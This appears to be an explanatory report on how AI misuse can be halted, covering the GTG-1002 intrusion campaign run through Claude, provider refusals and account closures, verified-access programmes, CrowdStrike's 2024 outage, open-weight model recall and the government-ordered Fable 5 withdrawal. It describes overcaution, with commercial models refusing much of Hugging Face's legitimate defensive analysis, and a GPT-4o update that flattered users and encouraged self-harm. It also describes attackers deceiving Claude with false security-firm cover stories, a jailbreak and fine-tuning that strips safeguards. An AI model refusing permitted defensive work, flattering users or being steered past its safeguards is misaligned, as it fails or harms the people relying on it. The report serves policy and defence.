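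LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and does not show that its figures are wrong. The campaign was also technically plausible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already built a similar system, which used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to accept. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of activity, but acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators did other work by hand or with other tools, the model's share was smaller. The account closures would also have disrupted the group less if it relied on Claude for half its work rather than nine tenths.

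Anthropic could notify the victims it had identified, but an organisation it had missed had no published indicators to search for.

### Who can stop a malicious deployer

Unlike Knight's staff and OpenAI's responders, who wanted the harm to end once they understood it, a malicious deployer wants the harm to continue and controls the program that runs the agent. A better stop button or a 30-minute rule is useless if the attacker is in charge of it. The stop must come from the model's provider (the company that runs the model service, usually the developer), from the host whose computers run the agent's program, or from the victim.

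The AI provider, the hosting company and the victim each see only part of the attack. The provider sees the requests but may not know whether the owner of the targeted system has agreed to a test. GTG-1002's operators exploited this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. The hosting company may notice that a rented machine is probing many networks, but security firms' machines do that too. The victim knows that it never authorised the activity, but often doesn't know who is behind it.

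The victim may also be the only one who can fully stop an attack. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams. Closing Claude accounts could not remove that access, but the victims could once they knew about it. Notifying victims promptly is therefore part of stopping such an attack. Delays like the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia can leave an intruder inside the victim's systems.

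### The provider's options

A provider can respond in four ways, which require progressively more knowledge about the user.

| Option | What the provider needs to know | What the attacker can do next | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | That the answer would help someone do harm | Ask again, or ask another model | Honest users with similar requests |
| Block a session | That the conversation as a whole points to an attack | Start a new session | Honest users, who lose work in progress |
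| Close an account | That its user is abusing it, and which other accounts the same group uses | Open or steal another account | Customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, or whose keys an attacker has stolen |
| Restrict a capability to verified users | Who each user is and what work they do | Use an unrestricted model, or steal a verified user's credentials | Honest users who cannot prove who they are |

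Refusing is the fastest option because it takes effect before the answer leaves the provider. But the software that decides whether to refuse may receive only a small part of the work, and GTG-1002's tasks looked legitimate in isolation. Refusals can also be inconsistent. When a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon.

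Blocking a session takes more of the conversation into account, though it may hurt honest users more than attackers. In April 2026 security researchers complained that once Claude's safeguards had flagged something in a conversation, they could reject even a simple follow-up message. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the researchers then had to start from scratch, which one of them called "absolutely obnoxious". GTG-1002 would have lost less, because Claude had kept detailed records of the group's campaign that allowed the operators to resume after an interruption.

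Closing an account ends all of its sessions at once, but a well-resourced group may have thousands of other accounts. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which means secretly using one model's answers to train another. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the technology group Alibaba (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The exchanges came from over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic describes as fraudulent, so closing any one account would have made almost no difference.

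Such accounts can also be hard to recognise. In another case, Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot AI sent nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude through 5,380 false accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, fewer than many ordinary users send. Because no single account stands out, the provider has to find what links them, such as shared payment details or similar requests. These are Anthropic's allegations about a competitor, and China's foreign ministry has rejected similar accusations from American agencies as groundless.

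Attackers also steal keys. Unwire.hk described a Russian-speaking operator who used stolen Claude keys to attack several victims. The account belongs to an innocent customer in such cases, so the provider does better to revoke the key and warn the customer than to close the account.

Restricting one model may divert an attacker to another. According to unwire.hk, the operators of 273 false accounts, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese developer Z.ai, first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. The restriction is still a partial success if the older model has weaker hacking abilities.

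### When one answer is enough

Closing an account works best against harm that needs continued access. A spy who loses the model halfway through a campaign has to replace it or do the remaining work by hand. A company copying a model is left with only the answers it has already collected. In the earlier formula, closing the account stops the growth of *rT*, the harm that increases with time.

A single answer may be enough to cause other kinds of harm, for example by supplying a missing step in making a pathogen more dangerous. Once the user has that answer, all the harm is residual harm, *R*, because the provider cannot take the answer back, even if it closes the account a minute later.

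For harm of this kind, the provider has to act before it knows what the user intends. In May 2026 someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which would give the chikungunya virus new abilities. Anthropic's biological safeguards blocked the request, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic chặn các nỗ lực sử dụng AI phục vụ nghiên cứu* (2026). The work was planned for a military research institute, but such research can also help develop vaccines and treatments. unwire.hk adds that the people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not establish whether they meant harm. The refusal may have hindered a weapons programme or ordinary research.

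A grant application is a long way from a weapon, and Anthropic considered the older model involved far too weak to really help with such research. It can no longer rule out that its stronger models could help, so it has tightened its restrictions on biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Closing an account after failed attempts can still help to prevent harm from a single answer. Suppose each request for a dangerous answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past a provider's software. A user who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99^100). If the provider closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. With ten accounts, the user gets 30 attempts and the chance rises to about 26 per cent. The real figures would differ because users learn from each refusal, but limiting attempts and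 making new accounts hard to get clearly both matter. However, an honest scientist could lose an account after three badly worded questions.

Many harmful uses fall between a long campaign and a single answer, because the user needs the model to build something but not to run it. unwire.hk describes a consultant in Bamako, Mali, who used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three national mobile networks and bypasses the court orders that the law requires for certain records. Anthropic believes the consultant has links to Mali's state security service. The platform runs on local models at its own site, so closing his Claude account does not affect what he has already installed. Closing the account while he was still building the platform might have left it unfinished.

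### Refusals that hindered defenders

Refusing dangerous requests in advance creates a problem for people who investigate attacks, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. It first tried Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable for its analysis, but they "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's own account, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by Z.ai, the company that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

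Such refusals show a limit of judging requests by their content, because a defender's log contains the same commands the attacker used. Suppose 1,000 people submit such material, and ten are attackers and the rest defenders. If the software cannot tell the two groups apart and blocks nine requests in ten, it will stop nine attackers and 891 defenders.

The safeguards hindered the defenders but not the agents behind the intrusion, because OpenAI had switched off some of its own safeguards for the test. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of Hugging Face's disclosure attracted more attention than the attack.

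The refusals probably hindered Hugging Face less than this contrast suggests. They affected its analysis of the log, but the company did not need a commercial model to close the weaknesses or revoke credentials. It also had a substitute available. A hospital or small business without the staff and computers to run a large model could have lost much more time.

Hugging Face stresses that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need one. Running such a model in July also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems, which no commercial service could have done.

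Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Verified access

The main developers respond with verified access, relaxing their safeguards for people who have shown who they are and what work they do. They can then allow a request from a hospital's security team that would be suspicious from a stranger.

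OpenAI launched its programme, now called Daybreak, as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added further tiers in April. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, and it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Verified users still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission, as OpenAI said at the launch.

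In November OpenAI added a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI first released it to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with extra identity checks and closer monitoring of high-risk requests.

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December 2026.

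| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | None |

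Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations supply their registration details. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, and Anthropic can withdraw access from anyone who breaks its policies.

These checks would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to sustain. The operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation now needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work to obtain Red Team Access. A state could still set up a front company or recruit someone inside a real one, but that takes time and leaves records for investigators. Closing an account is also more effective once the provider has verified its owner, because a new identity is much harder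 to get than a new e-mail address.

Verification helps less when a defender applies in the middle of an emergency. The intrusion at Hugging Face continued for 58 hours after the first leak. If the company had applied for Defense Access at the moment of that leak, which it had not yet noticed, a decision two days later, in line with Anthropic's target, would have come with only ten hours left. Defenders need to have both approval and a backup model in advance. Developers could help by granting temporary access within an hour to any organisation that can prove it controls the system under attack, and checking the remaining details later.

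Many victims also rely on outside specialists. In June 2026 OpenAI did not let approved users extend their access to customers, but it has since introduced more than 35 products and services run by partners. Anthropic requires a security firm to get a separate approval, which takes about a week, before serving clients. A firm that already has this approval can start work immediately, so it helps for a small company to ask about it before signing a contract.

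Some legitimate defenders will not qualify at all. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against another group like GTG-1002, but an honest hospital security team may have to work without the best models because its government could force it to hand over access.

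Approved users give up some privacy, because Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data to check for misuse. An organisation under attack may not want to send stolen passwords to another company, so verified access lacks the second benefit Hugging Face found in running its own model. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day cycle would work for another three and a half days on average, long enough for many intrusions of two to three hours each. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys for this tier and will require phishing-resistant login.

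According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Verification can reduce this disadvantage by giving more defenders the stronger tools, but it has no effect on attackers who don't need a provider's permission.

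## Copies beyond the developer's reach: the CrowdStrike update and open-weight models

A provider can cut off an attacker only while the model runs on machines the provider controls. The effect of a stop after copies have spread is easiest to measure in an accident unrelated to AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the fault had affected about 8.5 million machines, many of which needed repair by hand.

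### A 78-minute response and an 11-day repair

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company updates it with new versions of the program and with small content files that describe suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the content file of 19 July made the sensor look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The mismatch dated from a version of the sensor released in February. Earlier content files had not caused crashes because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never tried to read it.

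CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release of the update at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) dates the release to 18 July, which is correct in Microsoft's local Pacific time. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. A week later, its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) said that only some of these machines had sent crash reports. This is consistent with the estimate, because Microsoft collects only a sample of crash reports, from customers who agree to share them.

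Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected after 05:27 but did not repair those that had already loaded it. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a failure crashes the whole computer. It also loads early each time the computer starts, so a machine could crash again after every restart. CrowdStrike delivered the corrected file over the internet, so a machine could fetch it only if it stayed online long enough. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround for those that could not. Someone had to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported.

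Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to work on the recovery around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was roughly complete by 29 July. That was almost 11 days after the faulty file was withdrawn, about 200 times as long as the file had been available. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include sensors that never failed. If a quarter of all sensors had failed, 97 per cent online would mean that 12 per cent of the failed ones were still offline.

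Most of the harm therefore came after the stop. If the average affected machine was out of action for one day, the 8.5 million machines lost 204 million hours in total, of which at most 11 million fell within the 78 minutes. An earlier withdrawal would have spared some machines, but it would not have helped those that had already crashed.

### Releasing to a few machines first

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and watched them before continuing, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, even if it had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file. Without that trial, it would have had to withdraw the file within 47 seconds to limit the crashes to the same number, assuming that the file reached machines at a steady rate.

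CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to content files, which CrowdStrike designed to respond quickly to new attacks. It now releases these files in stages too, to larger and larger groups of machines with a waiting period after each step, and can withdraw a file if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

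Staged release can catch a fault like this one, which crashed machines soon after they received the file, but a fault that took a month to appear would pass through every stage unnoticed. The stages also have to test the change under real conditions. Knight Capital had copied its new code to its servers over several days, but the code had no orders to process until 1 August, so copying it gradually exposed no problems. In security software, staged release also makes the last group of customers wait longest for protection against a new attack.

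### After a developer withdraws an open-weight model

CrowdStrike knew who its customers were, and those customers wanted the repair. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy of the model's trained parameters, or weights, and some of those people may want to keep the ability that worries the developer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

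Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, learns a week later that it reliably helps with a dangerous task, and deletes it from the download page. If hosting sites also remove other copies, they create "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More determined users can still look for a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

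People who downloaded the model during the week still have it, and it works without any connection to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer update the safeguards on those copies or discontinue them.

Some users will also have changed the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples), merging it with another model, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. Many publish the results under new names. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Deleting the original leaves all these versions available.

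The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. If 100,000 people had downloaded the original model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it on request, 100 people would still have it, and any of them could upload it again.

### What others can still halt

Other organisations can halt some of the copies that the developer cannot reach.

| Who acts | What they can halt | What carries on |
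|---|---|---|
| A hosting site, from which people download models | Downloads of the versions it finds | Existing copies; renamed versions it misses; other sites |
| A company that rents out use of the model | Its own service | Other companies' services; private copies |
| A cloud provider | Machines rented by a customer it has identified | Machines in other clouds or on private premises |
| A court | Copies controlled by people and companies it can identify and has authority over | Copies held by unknown people or beyond its jurisdiction |

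Hosting sites first have to recognise the model. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to find models that break their rules, partly because they host so many models. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and to hide identifying marks in the weights. These methods could help a site find renamed versions, although users can defeat them with some effort. They also don't help with copies that outsiders cannot inspect.

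Cloud providers have more influence over large models than small ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise, which limits misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. If such a group rents its machines, the cloud provider can disconnect them once it knows what the group is doing. No outsider has control over machines the group owns, unless the chips contain an off-switch. The need for expertise also protects less than it seems to, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

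A court needs legal grounds for an order and someone to address it to. It might order a hosting site to remove a model or a company to stop renting it out. Altered versions complicate this because the original developer no longer controls them. Tse and colleagues write that under European Union rules, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities can become its legal provider. They add that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released open model to do harm.

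In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security vendor Check Point says of AI in general, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." That is true of a complete stop, but a partial one can still be useful. If the harm comes from many casual users, such as people who make fake images of their classmates, removing the most convenient copies could prevent much of it. A partial stop achieves far less when one determined user is enough to cause a disaster.

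Open release also makes an out-of-control agent harder to stop. A developer can cut off a hosted agent at the model service, but if the agent runs on a downloaded model, only its deployer, the owners of the machines and the services it uses can intervene. Tse and colleagues, however, leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

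### The gap between open and closed models

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. On 29 May, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the leading open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

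For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so small differences in the index should not be taken too seriously.

Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that it has widened slightly since October 2025. The gap may also be larger than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that such indexes test models in simple standard set-ups, without the software people normally use with them for programming.

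A stop that covers only hosted models can keep a capability from attackers only until open models match it. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and a government has it withdrawn in June because it is too good at hacking. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an open model of similar ability may have been available since May, and an attacker who can run it loses little from the withdrawal. If the government had acted in the first week of January, the stop would have denied attackers this ability for most of the four months, but probably not for longer.

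This reasoning applies to a stop meant to keep a capability out of reach. When a particular system is doing harm, as OpenAI's agents were in July, halting it ends what it is doing, no matter which other models exist. The four-month gap is an average across many skills, and a dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. If open developers held back their strongest models, the gap would grow.

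### The case for open release

Tse and colleagues describe several benefits of open models. Outside researchers can study a model's internal workings, which hosted services generally do not reveal. Defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. People can also adapt models to languages that large developers neglect, and companies and countries depend less on a few suppliers. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote this framework with Z.ai, which publishes open models and so has a commercial interest in the argument. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes releasing the weights of the most powerful systems, acknowledges most of the same benefits.

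Independent research can shorten the response delay, because the more people examine a model, the sooner somebody is likely to notice a danger. But the developer cannot recall copies already released, so the discovery is useful mainly for later models and for companies willing to withdraw or repair the versions they run. A developer can get some of this benefit before release by letting outside auditors examine the weights under controlled conditions.

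Nobody can withdraw an open model, which can be an advantage for defenders. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in the ITPro article that work built around a hosted model could be disrupted overnight if the model became unavailable. A hospital that uses a local copy to check its network would not have this problem, but an attacker's local copy would also keep working.

The argument about concentrated power involves a similar tradeoff. If only three companies could run capable models, those companies, or a government with authority over them, could cut off a political opponent as easily as a criminal. Widely held copies protect people from that abuse, but they also make justified shutdowns impossible.

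Which danger matters more depends on the worst thing the model can do. These benefits outweigh being unable to recall a model if its worst use is producing spam, but not if a single answer could cause a disaster, as in the earlier pathogen example. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a similar compromise, allowing open weights in its two lower capability tiers but not in the highest.

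Developers often argue that a new open model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that existing open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little from an attacker. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up. Twelve releases, each 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, would raise the danger by about 80 per cent.

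### Testing before release

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to find out before release what people could make the model do. Because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, the developer has to attack the model as well as test it in its original form. It can, for instance, fine-tune the model on dangerous material and measure how much more capable it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

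Developers also try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but with limited success so far. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders tested these safeguards, the best withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better, because a user cannot restore what the model never learned. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, the filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. The resulting model could answer few questions about biological threats unless it was given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering may also be poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

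### Staged release of a model

A developer that offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights can watch how people use the model and can still withdraw it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the danger of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework Z.ai co-wrote, which does not report what the tests found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

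CrowdStrike can pause an update when it has reached 10 per cent of its customers, but a developer cannot limit published weights to 10 per cent of the public. Even giving the weights to a small group is risky. If 50 partners each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. Letting the partners use the model on the developer's machines avoids this risk, but they can then run fewer kinds of test.

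People who intend to misuse the model also have a reason to behave well while the developer hosts it and wait until the weights are released. A trial without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a software update, whose faults can appear at any stage of the rollout.

A developer could keep the ability to stop a model by releasing only part of it. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so switching off the server disables every copy. The constant exchange between the two makes the model slower. Casper and colleagues also say that researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Users would lose the independence that makes open models attractive, so split deployment is more useful as a step before full release than as a replacement for it.

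### Preparing likely targets

When an AI system cannot be stopped, the remaining way to limit harm is to make the targets harder to hurt and quicker to recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For biological threats, companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, which blocks the user at a step no AI model can perform. A hospital can defend against cyberattacks by fixing weaknesses in its network, and keep offline backups so it can recover if an attack succeeds.

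In response to the CrowdStrike accident, Microsoft (2024) announced a remedy of this kind, a feature that lets administrators remotely repair Windows machines that cannot start. It could make recovery from another faulty update faster than the 11 days this one took, but it would not prevent such an update. Perez likewise proposes safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallback systems that do not depend on AI.

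Tse and colleagues treat this kind of preparation as part of the decision to release a model, because whether a model is too dangerous depends on how well a society can absorb its misuse. This is sensible but hard to apply, since a published model reaches every country at once. A developer that relies on DNA screening in one country has to consider buyers who can order DNA from another.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives potential targets some time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new type of software weakness, defenders may have about four months before an open model can find it. A bank that repairs its systems within one month would finish three months early, while a hospital that needs six months would be exposed for two. Developers can help by giving the slowest organisations early access to the closed model, so they can first fix the weaknesses it finds most easily.

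## Who may order a stop: the Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and the laws

In June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its public release. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all its users because it could not tell which of them were foreign. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the restriction as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

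### From Amazon's warning to the withdrawal

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general use, so it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block those that look dangerous.

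Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

The table combines Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

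| Date (2026, US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models were offline |
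| 26 June | Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic did not withdraw the models within the 90 minutes. It complied only after the letter, which took effect immediately and warned of criminal and civil penalties. It then needed about four hours and 40 minutes to take the models offline. The withdrawal came about a day after Jassy's call.

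The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw exporting Fable as a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the government first raised its objections on the morning of 12 June.

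Besides Amazon's warning, Nolan (2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reasons for the order. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organisations to the list they had approved for an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked, but the episode damaged their trust in Anthropic.

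### What the jailbreak showed

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described a much smaller incident, in which someone asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

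Anthropic later added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic then tried the task on other models, and every one produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

If these tests are right, the withdrawal did not keep anything in Amazon's report from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the tests. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had found weaknesses by asking questions any defender would ask.

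The government's better argument was that the small gap described in the report could be a sign of larger ones in Fable's safeguards. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic itself called dangerous. Anthropic has also said that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of these skills. A short pause to look for one would have been reasonable.

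An interruption of more than 18 days is harder to justify. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The main change was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts consider that impossible at present, and the government evidently settled for less.

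### Whether using a model is an export

No American law on AI lets an official order a running model offline. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had set up only voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before a release. The Commerce Department therefore used export law, which lets it write to a single company and immediately require a licence for particular exports. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

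The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is to require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it.

Many lawyers doubted that either power covers the use of a hosted model, since users receive answers to their questions but never the model's weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such use under the export rules, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against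 every foreign person, regardless of country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that giving someone access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a competitor can train a copy from the model's answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

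Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. But this is a stronger argument for blocking dangerous answers than for barring all foreigners from the model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

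Using export law also made the stop broader than the letter required. To do only what it required, Anthropic would have had to know which users were citizens or lawful permanent residents of the United States, and an e-mail address or payment card does not show this. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Officials can track chips by serial number, but they have no equivalent way to track people using a website.

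### What the withdrawal achieved and cost

The withdrawal shows that a developer can cut off a hosted model worldwide in a single evening. Anthropic did not have to find copies or repair customers' machines, as CrowdStrike did after its faulty update. Anthropic may have been preparing since the 1 p.m. phone call, so a company without warning might take longer. Users kept the code Fable 5 had already written.

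Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss of such a capable model "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. But Anthropic's other models remained available, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The same order a year after a model's release could halt many companies' agents mid-task, without the preparation needed to leave them in a safe state.

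Organisations that defend important systems had been using Anthropic's Mythos models to find weaknesses before attackers did. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some for longer. Rozenshtein notes that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

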